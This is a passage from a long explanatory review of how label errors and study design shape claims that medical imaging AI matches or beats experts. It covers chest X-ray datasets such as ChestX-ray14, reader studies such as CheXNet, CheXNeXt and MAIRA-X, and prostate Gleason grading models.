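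Large models are slow and expensive to run on millions of reports, so some teams have them label a sample and then train a smaller model on those labels. *High-Fidelity Pseudo-label Generation by Large Language Models* (2025) describes one such labeler, and *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2025) used the same approach to cover 76 findings instead of the usual 13.

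A labeler trained this way can inherit its teacher's mistakes, just as an image model can. The small models in *ChestPheNoT* (2026) were trained on labels that came partly from CheXbert, and they scored below it on reports like those in their training data. On reports from another institution, the largest of them scored two points above CheXbert, although part of that lead may come from how the researchers matched two different lists of findings. Uncertain findings were still the hardest to label.

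The best evidence that newer labelers correct older labels comes from chest CT scans. Yamagishi (2026), in *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels*, had GPT-5.4 relabel 24,434 reports from a public dataset. GPT-5.4's labels matched the existing ones 96.4% of the time. Radiologists then reviewed 97 of the disagreements and judged GPT-5.4 correct in 72. In the other 25, replacing the old label would have introduced an error.

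Agreement between two automatic labelers is weaker evidence than a radiologist's review. *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (2026) checked one automatic labeler with another that was told to follow the first one's conventions, so the two could easily make the same mistake. Even a perfect labeler recovers only what the radiologist wrote in the report. Jain and colleagues found that the labels a radiologist assigned from reading reports often disagreed with labels assigned from the images.

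### CheXNet and the four radiologists

In *CheXNet*, Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) trained a 121-layer neural network on ChestX-ray14 to detect pneumonia, and concluded that it did so "at a level exceeding practicing radiologists". They based this on a test with 420 other images from the same collection, which four Stanford radiologists labeled without knowing anything about the patients.

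The test had no reference standard. Rajpurkar and colleagues compared each radiologist with the other three and with CheXNet, compared CheXNet with all four radiologists, and averaged the results. Their measure was F1, which for two readers is

F1 = 2 × (images both call positive) ÷ (first reader's positives + second reader's positives)

If one reader marks 50 images, another marks 60, and they have 22 in common, F1 is 44 ÷ 110, or 0.40. It would be 1 if they had marked the same images.

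CheXNet's average F1 score was 0.435. The radiologists scored 0.356, 0.365, 0.383 and 0.442, with a mean of 0.387, so one of the four scored higher than the model. The F1 score between two readers is the same whichever one is treated as the reference, so the radiologists' agreement with one another can be separated from their agreement with CheXNet. Their average F1 with one another was about 0.37, which means they agreed with CheXNet more than they agreed among themselves.

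This can happen even if the model is no more accurate than they are. Suppose three readers look at ten X-rays, and a model has learned to give the answer most readers would give.

| X-rays | Reader A | Reader B | Reader C | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| 1 | Wrong | Right | Right | Right |
| 1 | Right | Wrong | Right | Right |
| 1 | Right | Right | Wrong | Right |
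| 1 | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| 1 | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| 1 | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Total right | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Any two of the readers agree on six of the ten X-rays. The model agrees with each reader on eight, because it never makes a mistake that only one reader would make. A study that scored them by mutual agreement would therefore rank the model first, even though the model and the three readers are each right on seven.

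In *TextRay*, Laserson, Lantsman and colleagues (2018) found this pattern with real radiologists. They trained a model on report-mined labels from 959,000 studies and had three radiologists check for each of 12 findings. On fluid in the lungs, the radiologists agreed with one another 63.9% of the time, with the original report 61.3%, and with the model 73.0%. The model was also significantly ahead on two other findings and significantly behind on two. The radiologists' greater agreement with the model than with the reports suggests that the model averaged out some of the reports' individual quirks, but agreement doesn't show who was right.

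Pneumonia is especially hard to judge this way. Rajpurkar and colleagues note that the same shadow on an X-ray may be called pneumonia if the patient has a fever and a cough, and given a vaguer name otherwise. Neither the radiologists nor the model was given the patients' symptoms. The paper also gives no score for the mined labels on the 420 images, so it doesn't show whether CheXNet improved on the labels it learned from.

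### Would four other radiologists have lost?

Rajpurkar and colleagues reported that CheXNet's lead was statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.005 to 0.084. They calculated the interval by randomly resampling the 420 test images 10,000 times and recomputing the scores each time, always with the same four radiologists. The interval therefore accounts for chance in the choice of images but not in the choice of radiologists.

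Oakden-Rayner and Palmer (2020), in *Docs are ROCs*, used meta-analysis methods to reanalyze the comparison between CheXNet and four radiologists. They treated each radiologist as a small study with its own sensitivity and specificity, and fitted a single ROC curve to the four results. The radiologists' AUC was 0.73, with a confidence interval from 0.66 to 0.83. CheXNet's was 0.77, inside that range. They concluded that a significant difference was unlikely, since the comparison had only four readers and about 60 cases of pneumonia. They could not run a formal test of the difference, and they had to read the radiologists' results off a published graph.

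Oakden-Rayner and Palmer mainly criticized the practice of averaging readers' sensitivities and specificities separately. Suppose one radiologist has 90% sensitivity and 60% specificity, and another has 60% sensitivity and 90% specificity. On a typical ROC curve through both points, an equally skilled reader with 75% specificity would have about 80% sensitivity. Averaging separately gives 75% for both, which describes a reader less skilled than either radiologist and easier for a model to beat. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer cite a review that found such averages in at least 70% of papers comparing AI with people. The averaging made little difference for CheXNet, where the small number of readers was the larger problem.

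### CheXNeXt and labels that could only turn positive

A year later, *Deep learning for chest radiograph diagnosis* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2018) tested a successor, CheXNeXt, on all 14 findings. This time the test had a reference standard, the majority vote of three radiologists who specialize in the heart and lungs. Nine other radiologists, three of them senior trainees, read the same 420 images for comparison. The table gives the four findings on which the difference between the model and these nine radiologists was statistically significant.

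| Finding | Radiologists' AUC | CheXNeXt's AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 0.808 | 0.862 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.888 | 0.831 |
| Hiatal hernia (part of the stomach pushed up into the chest) | 0.985 | 0.851 |
| Emphysema | 0.911 | 0.704 |

CheXNeXt did better than the radiologists on one finding and worse on three, with no significant difference on the other ten. For pneumonia, one of the ten, its AUC was 0.851 against the radiologists' 0.823, and the interval for the difference ran from −0.087 to 0.125. With intervals this wide, the study could not have detected moderate differences in either direction. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer point out that the study's intervals, like those in the CheXNet test, also did not account for the choice of readers.

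Some apparent differences in skill came from terminology. The six fully qualified radiologists identified 49.5% of masses, while CheXNeXt identified 75.4%. But radiologists often marked a mass as a nodule, which is a smaller lump. When Rajpurkar and colleagues merged the two categories, most of the gap disappeared. The radiologists' sensitivity rose to 66.7%, and CheXNeXt's was 72.3%.

The researchers knew that many of the mined labels were wrong, so they trained in two stages. In the first, they trained several networks on the original labels and averaged their predictions. They then relabeled the training images, marking a finding as present if either the original label or the averaged prediction was positive. In the second stage, they trained new networks on the new labels.

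This rule makes sense if most of the errors are omissions. Suppose 100 of 1,000 X-rays show fluid around the lungs, and the mined labels mark fluid in 60 of those and in 10 healthy images. The labels then contain 50 errors, 40 of them omissions. If the first networks detect 30 of the 40 missing cases and also flag 20 more healthy images, the new labels have 10 omissions and 30 false positives, or 40 errors. If the networks detect only 5 of the missing cases and flag the same 20 healthy images, the total rises to 65.

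The number of positive labels went up for all 14 findings. Performance improved on 11 and got worse on 3. The rule can't remove a false positive label, so an image with "clear without infiltrate" in its report would keep its infiltration label. It can also turn the first networks' false positives into training labels. Rajpurkar and colleagues relabeled the tuning images in the same way, so the labels they used to choose the final networks could contain the same kind of error.

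### The CheXpert model against its own labels

Irvin and colleagues came closer to testing whether a model can beat its labelers. Their test set had 500 studies, and the majority vote of five radiologists was the reference standard. Three other radiologists read the same images, and the researchers also scored the labels their software had mined from the original reports.

On cardiomegaly, fluid in the lungs and pleural effusion, the model did better than each of the three radiologists but not better than their majority vote. It beat two of the three on consolidation and none on atelectasis. The researchers did not test these differences for statistical significance.

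To score the mined labels, the researchers calculated a best case, in which every uncertain label was correct, and a worst case, in which every one was wrong. The model's curve was level with or above the best case on four of the five findings, all except atelectasis. The model therefore at least matched the labels it learned from, and it probably surpassed them on most findings.

Reports that leave out an enlarged heart may explain part of this. If only some radiologists mention a moderately enlarged heart, a model with a low enough threshold can catch the cases the others left out, as happened with the microaneurysms that most retinal graders overlooked. But the reference standard also favored the model, because the five radiologists, like the model, saw only the images, while the radiologists who wrote the reports were answering a doctor's question about a particular patient. The model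 predicted what people would mark on the image better than the mined labels did, but it wasn't necessarily a better diagnostician than the people who wrote the reports.

### Adjudicated tests on two collections

In *Chest Radiograph Interpretation with Deep Learning Models* (2019), Majkowska, Mittal and colleagues combined training labels that took little work to produce with a labor-intensive test, as Krause and colleagues had done for retinal photographs. A language model extracted labels for more than 560,000 training images from a hospital network's reports. Radiologists reviewed about 37,000 other images, some of them from ChestX-ray14, to reduce the effect of errors in the extracted labels.

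For testing, panels of three radiologists adjudicated 1,818 images from the hospital network and 1,962 from ChestX-ray14, discussing disagreements anonymously online. *Developing Deep Learning Models for Chest X-rays with Adjudicated Image Labels* (Steiner and Shetty, 2019) reports that these discussions often confirmed difficult findings that only one radiologist had noticed at first. A majority vote, as used in the CheXNeXt study, would have counted those findings as absent.

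Four other radiologists read the test images, and the models performed about as well as they did on all four findings: pneumothorax, nodule or mass, fracture, and airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lung). The models often detected findings that the radiologists consistently missed, and the reverse was also common, so using both might work better than using either alone.

The same four radiologists found about 79% of the pneumothoraxes in ChestX-ray14 but 52% of those in the hospital network's images, probably because the second set had harder cases. A model with 65% sensitivity, at the same specificity, would look much worse than a radiologist on the first set and much better on the second. The models' results also varied, with an AUC for nodules and masses of 0.91 on ChestX-ray14 and 0.72 on the hospital network's images, after an adjustment to reflect how common the finding is in practice.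 "Radiologist-level" therefore describes a result on a particular set of images and can't be compared across studies that used different sets.

### Reader studies of current models

Results from the next few years were mixed. In 2019, Ridley reported in *AI outperforms physicians for interpreting chest x-rays* that an algorithm was more accurate than 15 physicians. In 2023, AuntMinnie's *Radiologists outperform chest x-ray AI* reported that radiologists did better than four commercial products, which had particular trouble with complex cases. Louis Plesner, who led that study, suggested that the products' main weakness was that they could not use the patient's history or earlier images.

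The threshold can make a large difference to such results. Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports* describes a product that flagged 99.1% of abnormal X-rays, compared with 72.3% for the radiologists' reports. Sensitivity alone can't show which was better. The gap was much smaller for X-rays with critical abnormalities, at 99.8% against 93.5%.

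By early 2026, the FDA had cleared more than 35 AI devices for chest X-rays, and researchers had moved on to models that answer questions or write whole reports. In *ReXVQA*, Pal, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave multiple-choice questions about 200 randomly chosen cases to three trainee radiologists and to MedGemma, a model that interprets images and text. MedGemma answered 83.8% correctly and the best trainee 77.3%, a difference of about 13 questions. Pal and colleagues call this the first time that AI consistently exceeded experts at reading chest X-rays.

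That goes well beyond the evidence. The human readers were trainees, and the size of the lead is uncertain with so few questions. GPT-4o wrote the questions and the correct answers from the radiologists' reports, without the images, so the score measures how well each participant could reproduce the report. In a separate check of 200 questions, radiologists found only one that didn't match its image. This makes gross errors unlikely, but the original radiologists could still have missed findings.

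Human readers often disagree with the report too. *CheXthought* (Sharma, Long et al., 2026) collected more than 100,000 new readings of 50,312 X-rays from the CheXpert collection. Trainees and fellows did about two thirds of the readings. Readers averaged less than 30% on a score of how closely their conclusions matched the original report. Differences in what they knew about the patient seem to explain little of the disagreement. Among people who read the same image, those who referred to the patient's history scored only 1.4 percentage points higher than those who didn't. The researchers point out that each report is one reader's interpretation and may be wrong.

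Some evaluations of commercial products use reports in the same way. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Accuracy of an Artificial Intelligence Tool for Pulmonary Abnormalities*, a study of a product used with patients in São Paulo, took its reference standard from specialists' reports with the help of language models, so it could not show whether the product outperformed those specialists.

The clearest recent comparison between a model and its labelers involves MAIRA-X, which writes chest X-ray reports. Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues developed it on 3.1 million studies from the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group (*Closing the Performance Gap Between AI and Radiologists in Chest X-Ray Reporting*, 2025). Nine radiologists then rated reports on 600 new cases, three to each report, without knowing whether MAIRA-X or a Mayo radiologist had written them.

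| | Radiologists' reports | MAIRA-X's reports |
|---|---|---|
| No critical error | 97.0% | 95.3% |
| No changes needed | 84.5% | 79.4% |
| At least one finding or device left out | 8.0% | 12.7% |
| At least one incorrect sentence | 11.0% | 12.3% |

MAIRA-X came close to the radiologists it had learned from but didn't surpass them, and the differences in the first two rows were statistically significant. Most of the gap came from omissions. The model may have learned to leave things out because the radiologists whose reports it was trained on sometimes did. The gap is still much smaller than in an earlier study of another system, in which 18% of AI-written reports contained a critical error. The researchers selected half of the 600 cases to include more tubes and catheters, which are hard for both radiologists and the model.

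Blind ratings don't treat the original report as the truth, but the raters can still make the same errors as the people who wrote it. Some disease is also hard for anyone to see on an X-ray. *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* cites a study of emergency patients who had both an X-ray and a CT scan, in which the X-rays showed only 43.5% of the lung opacities visible on CT. A model and a panel of radiologists could agree on every one of those X-rays and still miss more than half of the opacities.

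Commercial products differ widely when they are tested on detecting a disease rather than matching a report. *Comparative Radiology Study Reveals 'Significant Variability' with AI CXR Software* (Hall, 2026) describes a comparison of products from seven manufacturers, in which sensitivity for lung cancer ranged from 20.8% to 77.8%. Different thresholds may explain part of that range.

Most hospitals want to know whether radiologists work better with the software than without it. EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading but Not Accuracy* describes a 2026 study in which the same radiologists read X-rays with and without AI. They were faster with it but not more accurate. *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025) also reports that radiologists worked faster, in this case with a model that explains its conclusions step by step. The explanations made them more confident, which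 helps patients only if the model is right.

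## Emphysema labels and chest drains: systematic errors that chest X-ray models learned

Wrong labels do the most harm when the same mistake appears on many images that look alike. In *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets*, the radiologist Oakden-Rayner (2019) looked for such mistakes in ChestX-ray14, the NIH collection whose labels for 14 findings were mined from reports. Oakden-Rayner first browsed about 100 images from each class to see what the labels seemed to mean, then checked a separate random sample of 50 per class.

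The collection's documentation doesn't define its labels, so the audit used two rules. Under the permissive rule, a label was right if the image could plausibly show the finding. The clinical rule was closer to what a radiologist would report. The table gives the share of labels that were right under each rule. The last column gives the figures that Wang and colleagues, who built the collection, got by comparing their software's labels with the text of reports from Indiana.

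| Label | Right, permissive rule | Right, clinical rule | Right when compared with reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiatal hernia | 94% | 78% | No figure |
| Pneumothorax | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Atelectasis | 80% | 50% | 99% |
| Normal | 76% | 62% | 87% |
| Cardiomegaly | 70% | 52% | 100% |
| Mass | 64% | 46% | 75% |
| Fibrosis (scarring) | 46% | 26% | No figure |
| Emphysema | 14% | 10% | No figure |

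### Two meanings of emphysema

Emphysema usually means a lung disease in which the air sacs break down and the lungs overexpand. Radiologists also write "subcutaneous emphysema" for a different condition, in which air is trapped under the skin. In 86% of the images labeled emphysema, the patient had air under the skin. The labeling software had apparently detected the word "emphysema" and ignored "subcutaneous".

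The software would make the same mistake on each new report, so collecting more reports wouldn't fix this. The most common label for X-rays that show air under the skin is probably wrong, so a model trained on these labels should learn to call that air emphysema.

The published results fit this prediction. Rajpurkar and colleagues extended CheXNet to all 14 findings and tested it against the collection's own labels. It did best on emphysema, with an AUC of 0.937. Its successor, CheXNeXt, was tested against the specialists' readings and did worst on emphysema, with an AUC of 0.704, compared with 0.911 for the comparison radiologists.

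A model could score an AUC of about 0.93 on the first test without detecting lung emphysema. Suppose it detects air under the skin perfectly and ranks all other images at random, and that no image without the "emphysema" label shows air under the skin. The model would rank 86% of the labeled images above every unlabeled one, and the remaining 14% would rank above a random unlabeled image half the time. Its AUC would be 0.86 + 0.14 × 0.5 = 0.93, but it would do no better than chance at detecting actual lung emphysema.

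The contrast between 0.937 and 0.704 is only suggestive, because they come from different models and different test images. Rajpurkar and colleagues chose CheXNeXt's 420 test images so that at least 50 had each mined label. If the audit's proportions hold, about 43 of every 50 images labeled "emphysema" showed air under the skin, so the test had an unusually large share of the images most likely to mislead the model. CheXNeXt might do better on ordinary patients. True emphysema was probably rare in the test, which would help explain the wide confidence interval (0.567 to 0.833).

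Rajpurkar and colleagues suggest another cause. Emphysema changes both lungs evenly, which may make it harder for a network to recognize than a spot in one place. Their relabeling step couldn't have corrected the emphysema labels, because it could only add positive labels.

### Hernias and enlarged hearts

After emphysema, CheXNet's highest AUCs against the mined labels were for cardiomegaly (0.925) and hiatal hernia (0.916). CheXNeXt did significantly worse than radiologists on only these three findings. On nine of the other 11, CheXNeXt's AUC against the specialists' labels was higher than CheXNet's against the mined labels, so the specialists' test wasn't harder for every finding.

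Label faults could also explain the losses on cardiomegaly and hernia, though the evidence is weaker. Nearly a third of the cardiomegaly labels were wrong even under the permissive rule, and Jain and colleagues found that reports often leave out an enlarged heart. Hernia labels were almost always right, but Oakden-Rayner saw many unlabeled hernias while browsing the images. Hernia is also the rarest of the 14 labels, on less than 0.5% of images, and Rajpurkar and colleagues blame the shortage of examples. Rarity can't fully explain the three losses, because CheXNeXt matched the radiologists on pneumonia, fibrosis and edema, whose labels were also uncommon.

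The share of wrong labels also doesn't predict on which findings CheXNeXt scored below the radiologists. Mass and fibrosis labels were less accurate than cardiomegaly labels, but CheXNeXt scored slightly higher than the radiologists on masses (0.909 against 0.886) and lower on fibrosis by a margin that could be due to chance. The images with wrong emphysema labels share an obvious visual pattern. The wrong mass labels may be scattered over images with little in common, in which case they would mostly cancel out in training, but this is a guess because the audit doesn't describe those images.

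A model can learn some of its labels' errors and still be more accurate than the labels. The current version of the CheXNet paper gives no score for the mined pneumonia labels, but Oakden-Rayner attributes one to CheXNet's developers, an F1 of 0.288 against the radiologists' readings. That is well below CheXNet's 0.435 and every individual radiologist's score. If all these figures come from the same test, CheXNet agreed with radiologists much more closely than its training labels did.

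### What radiologists leave out of reports

Reports also leave out findings other than enlarged hearts. Oakden-Rayner gives the example of a report that says only "no change compared to previous". The software can mislabel an X-ray with such a report as "normal". These reports may be common in ChestX-ray14, because 84% of its images come from patients with more than one X-ray and 45% from patients with more than ten. In the audit, 12 of the 50 images labeled "normal" did not look normal even under the permissive rule.

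If the test labels also come from reports, the test favors models that miss the same findings the reports omit. A model that detects a hernia the report doesn't mention is scored as having a false positive, while a model that has learned to ignore such hernias is scored as having a true negative.

The audit has better measurements of this kind of omission for a second collection, MURA, which contains 40,561 X-rays of shoulders, arms and hands from Stanford. Radiologists labeled these studies normal or abnormal while reporting them, so no software had to read the reports. Oakden-Rayner reviewed 714 of the images and found that the radiologists had marked 92% of the fractures as abnormal but only 60% of the cases of degenerative joint disease (worn joints). The Stanford team said privately that many of its radiologists had taken "normal" to mean normal for the patient's age.

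A model trained on those labels had the same weakness. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) report an AUC of 0.98 for images with implanted hardware and 0.76 for images with degenerative disease. Part of that difference must be because a metal plate is much easier to see than a slightly narrowed joint.

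### Chest drains

About 80% of the pneumothorax images in ChestX-ray14 show a chest drain, the tube that lets out air trapped around the lung. In many of these images, the lung has already expanded again and the only visible sign of the pneumothorax is its treatment, though the label may still describe the patient fairly. Pneumothorax labels were right 90% of the time overall, but only 60% of the time when there was no drain.

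Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tested what a model learns from such images, using a network that another researcher had trained to reproduce CheXNet. A radiologist reviewing its errors noticed that many of the pneumothoraxes it missed had no drain, and then sorted the pneumothorax images in the test set by whether a drain was visible. The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for pneumothoraxes with a drain and 0.77 for those without. It therefore performed worst on the patients who most needed a diagnosis, since an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal while a treated one is usually harmless.

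The gap doesn't prove that the network relied on drains. The test set still used the mined pneumothorax labels, and only about 60% of those were right on images without a drain. Even a perfect detector would rank the wrongly labeled 40% no better than chance, giving an AUC of about 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80, not far above the network's 0.77. Pneumothoraxes without drains may also be smaller and harder to see. The same paper describes a hip-fracture model that had accurate labels and detected 98% of fractures overall but only 90% of subtle ones.

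Other evidence points more directly to drains. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had a program group the pneumothorax images by the features the network computed from them, without information about drains. In the group where the network made few errors, 84% of the images had a drain, compared with 17% in the group where it made many. In one of CheXNeXt's published examples, the model correctly detected a pneumothorax, but the heat map of the regions that influenced it highlighted the chest tube. A more conclusive test would be to erase the drain from an image and see whether the model's score falls.

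A test set with the same labels can't reveal that a model uses this shortcut. If 80% of the positive test images have a drain and none of the negative ones do, a model that recognizes only drains has an AUC of 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90. The real figure would be lower because doctors also insert drains for other reasons.

Testing a model on images from a second hospital may not reveal these errors. Oakden-Rayner (2021), in *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design*, points out that outside test sets often get their labels in the same way as the training set, so the same errors count as correct answers in both. Having experts label the test images by eye would reveal the confusion over emphysema and the missing hernias. Detecting a reliance on drains also requires reporting results separately for patients with and without drains, because the average mostly reflects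 patients who have them. Cheplygina and Jiménez-Sánchez (2023) collected 3,500 chest-drain annotations for ChestX-ray14, which make that comparison easier.

### How far to trust the audit

One person reviewed the images, and there were only 50 per class. The 14% for emphysema is 7 images, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 26%. Even at 26%, most emphysema labels would be wrong. The 60% for pneumothorax without a drain is much less certain, because it probably comes from only about ten images. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also report 90% as the accuracy of the labels with a drain, but in the audit it is the accuracy of all pneumothorax labels.

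The reviewer used the public versions of the images, which have fewer shades of gray than the originals. The heart often appeared solid white and hid anything behind it. The reviewer also had no patient histories, so some labels that looked wrong may have been right for reasons the X-ray didn't show. But models trained on the collection use the same reduced images and can't learn a finding that isn't visible in them. The permissive rule also counted doubtful labels as correct.

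For each of the 14 findings, Oakden-Rayner's audit checked only images that already had that label, so it doesn't measure how many cases the labels missed. This weakens the conclusion that much of the inaccuracy comes from incomplete reports, because a finding left out of a report leads to a missing label. A wrong positive label must have another cause, such as a software error, a radiologist's mistake or a finding that the radiologist knew about from another test.

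The dataset's makers do not appear to have published a reply. In their documentation, they say they expect the labels to be more than 90% accurate. That is compatible with much of the audit, because the makers compared the labels with reports, while Oakden-Rayner compared them with images. But they published accuracy figures for only the original eight findings, and emphysema was one of six they added later.

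### Audits from 2025 and 2026

Later work suggests that software errors are a large part of the problem in other collections. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, Rafferty and Rajan (2025) had two radiologists review 120 images each from CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, a large collection from a Boston hospital. The radiologists agreed with 49% to 59% of the labels, but with only 20% to 40% of those for pneumothorax.

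Both collections include the original reports, so Rafferty and Rajan could check disputed labels against them. In CheXpert, at least one radiologist disputed the label on 70 images, and the reports supported the radiologists on 64. The results for MIMIC-CXR were similar. The software had labeled one image "pneumonia" even though its report read "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia". Better labeling software could correct mistakes like this one. Nobody outside the NIH can run the same check on ChestX-ray14, because its reports aren't public.

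These percentages don't estimate the error rates of the whole collections, because the sample had equal numbers of images from six classes. The radiologists agreed with only 15% to 40% of the "lung cancer" labels, partly because the study had used that name for a broader label, "lung lesion". The two radiologists disagreed on about a fifth of the images, usually because one saw the labeled finding and the other saw nothing or couldn't tell.

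Rafferty and Rajan also tested how well models transfer between collections. A network trained on ChestX-ray14 had an average AUC of 0.92 on held-out images from the same collection, 0.65 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.52 on CheXpert. Different labeling habits may contribute to the drop, but the images also differ enough that another network could identify almost perfectly which of four collections an X-ray came from.

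Vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, can fail on pneumothorax in a different way, by missing every case. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models* (Kale and Bajwa, 2026) tested five small open models on ChestX-ray14 images, including 432 with a pneumothorax label. Lingshu detected 67% of these and MedGemma 38%. HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL detected none, yet gave fluent explanations, such as that the lungs were fully inflated.

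A model that relied on drains to detect pneumothorax would have labeled many of these images positive. In a sample of 150, Qwen2.5-VL labeled 53% as showing a drain but none as showing a pneumothorax. Some of those negative results may have been correct, if the drain had already cleared the pneumothorax. Kale and Bajwa therefore repeated the test on 432 images in which radiologists had outlined the pneumothorax. Both models again detected none, even among the 144 largest. These images appear to come from the same NIH archive, so the second test replaces the doubtful labels but doesn't show how the models perform at another hospital.

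Multimodal models also scored at chance on pneumothorax-related findings in *Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models for Central Venous Catheter Assessment*, a study of intensive-care X-rays with few positive cases.

Mislabeled training images are probably not the main reason for the zero scores. Kale and Bajwa trained a simple classifier on the two failing models' internal features, and it could detect pneumothorax. The models had computed at least some of the relevant information, but their outputs were still negative.

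## Gleason grading: prostate cancer models judged by specialist pathologists

Chest X-ray labels are often wrong because a report leaves out a finding. A pathologist's report on prostate cancer usually does include a grade, which doctors use to decide whether to monitor the patient or treat him with surgery or radiation. But another pathologist might have graded the same slide differently. Nagpal, Foote and colleagues (2019), in *Development and validation of a deep learning algorithm for improving Gleason scoring*, cite studies in which pathologists disagreed on 30% to 53% of cases.

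### One slide, four possible grade groups

The Gleason system grades a tumor by the shape of the glands it forms. Pattern 3 consists of small, separate glands. In pattern 4 the glands are poorly formed or fused, and in pattern 5 the cells grow in nests or cords. Patterns 1 and 2 no longer appear in biopsy reports.

Bulten, Balkenhol and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial intelligence assistance significantly improves Gleason grading of prostate biopsies by pathologists*, explain how pathologists turn patterns into a grade. The Gleason score is the sum of the two most common patterns, with the most common first. If a biopsy also contains a smaller area of a higher pattern, that pattern replaces the second number. The score determines the grade group, from 1 to 5: 3+3 is group 1, 3+4 is group 2, 4+3 is group 3, any score of 8 is group 4, and 9 or 10 is group 5.

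Suppose four pathologists look at the same biopsy.

| What the pathologist sees | Gleason score | Grade group |
|---|---|---|
| 60% pattern 3, 40% pattern 4 | 3+4 = 7 | 2 |
| 45% pattern 3, 55% pattern 4 | 4+3 = 7 | 3 |
| 60% pattern 3, 35% pattern 4, 5% pattern 5 | 3+5 = 8 | 4 |
| 45% pattern 3, 50% pattern 4, 5% pattern 5 | 4+5 = 9 | 5 |

The first two pathologists disagree about how to grade 15% of the tumor, and the third differs from the first only in seeing a small patch of pattern 5. The fourth agrees with the second about the 15% and with the third about the patch, and so assigns a grade group three higher than the first does.

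Real slides can be just as ambiguous. In *Case ID*, a page from the reference library of the International Society of Urological Pathology (ISUP), one expert graded a biopsy 3+4 but found it hard to decide whether it had any pattern 4. Another estimated 50% to 60% pattern 4 and graded it 4+3, adding that the main difficulty was judging the percentage from images on a screen.

Pathologists therefore have to decide where pattern 3 ends and pattern 4 begins, although gland shapes vary continuously, and to estimate areas by eye. Their errors in estimating areas are probably mostly random, but the boundary between patterns is a convention, and pathologists who trained together may all draw it in the same place.

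### Google's model and 29 general pathologists

Nagpal and colleagues, most of them at Google, built a model to grade slides from surgically removed prostates. Pathologists spent about 900 hours outlining regions on 912 slides, which yielded 112 million small image patches. (The paper's abstract gives 1,226 slides.) A neural network learned to classify each patch as tumor-free or as Gleason pattern 3, 4 or 5. A second, much simpler program learned from 1,159 graded slides to convert the amount of each pattern into a grade group.

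The test used 331 slides from other patients. At least three general pathologists reviewed each slide, and then one of three specialists in urological pathology, working alone, read their comments and decided the grade. This method is weaker than the adjudication of retinal photographs, in which all the specialists had to agree. The researchers dropped 20 slides for which the specialist could not give a confident diagnosis, so some of the hardest cases are missing.

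The model matched the specialist's grade group on 70% of slides, and 29 general pathologists matched it on 61% on average, with groups 4 and 5 counted as one. Only ten of the 29 graded every slide. They averaged 64%, with scores from 53% to 73%, and the model scored higher than eight of them. The other 19 each graded about 50 slides and averaged 60%. The ten are the fairer comparison because they graded the same slides as the model, and its lead over them was six percentage points, compared with nine over all 29.

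It is less clear whether the model outperformed the people who labeled its training data. The study involved 35 pathologists: the 29 general pathologists, the three specialists, and three others who worked only on the training and tuning slides. These three were either formerly certified in the US or certified outside North America. The article does not report how much of the rest of the training material the specialists labeled. If they labeled much of it, the model beat pathologists who were less expert than some of the people who labeled its training data.

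Three pathologists outlined every region on 79 of the test slides. Where they disagreed between patterns 3 and 4, the model's scores for the two patterns shifted gradually with the share of pathologists who chose each, as they should in a network trained with cross-entropy. Nagpal and colleagues suggest using these intermediate scores to define finer grades, such as a pattern 3.5.

The grade of a biopsy matters more to the patient than the grade of a prostate that surgeons have already removed, because doctors use it to help decide whether to operate. In *Reply*, a response to critics, Nagpal, Liu and colleagues (2019) acknowledged that they had not tested their model on biopsies. The group then developed a second model with a network architecture designed for biopsies. In *Robust, credible, and interpretable AI-based histopathological prostate cancer grading*, Westhaeusser, Fuhlert and colleagues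 (2024) list this second model among the algorithms that have reached the level of pathologists.

### Labels from Dutch reports and from one Swedish specialist

In 2020, two European groups published biopsy models trained on very different labels. For the Dutch model, Bulten's group at Radboud University Medical Center collected 5,759 biopsies from the hospital's routine work and took the training grades from its pathology reports. The group kept 550 biopsies for testing.

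Three specialists set the reference standard for the test biopsies. They first graded each biopsy independently, and a majority vote settled the smaller differences. When the differences were larger, the specialist whose grade was furthest from the other two saw their grades, without names, and could reconsider. The specialists settled any remaining disagreements in a meeting. This procedure puts pressure on the specialist who disagrees, who may be the only one to have noticed a small area of pattern 5.

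On 100 of these biopsies, the model did better than 10 of 15 comparison readers, two of whom were still in training. One of the specialists had picked the 20 benign biopsies to include conditions that resemble cancer, and the other 80 were spread evenly over the five grade groups, so the set was harder than routine work. Because the readers came from outside the project, the result doesn't show that the model improved on the Dutch reports it had learned from.

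The readers and the model seem to have made partly different mistakes. When Bulten and colleagues had 14 readers grade the biopsies again with the model's output beside the image, the readers' median weighted kappa rose from 0.799 to 0.872, and as a group they did better than the model alone. On 87 biopsies that 24 international experts had graded, the median rose from 0.733 to 0.786. The gain may have been smaller there because the model had learned Dutch grading, or because the biopsies came from another laboratory.

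Ström and colleagues' Swedish model learned from the grades of a single specialist. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Urooncology*, they trained it on 6,682 slides from 976 men and tested it on 1,631 slides from another 246 men. It distinguished cancer from benign tissue with an AUC of 0.997. Grading is harder than detection, and Bulten and colleagues say only that the model graded at the level of pathologists, within the limits of the study's design.

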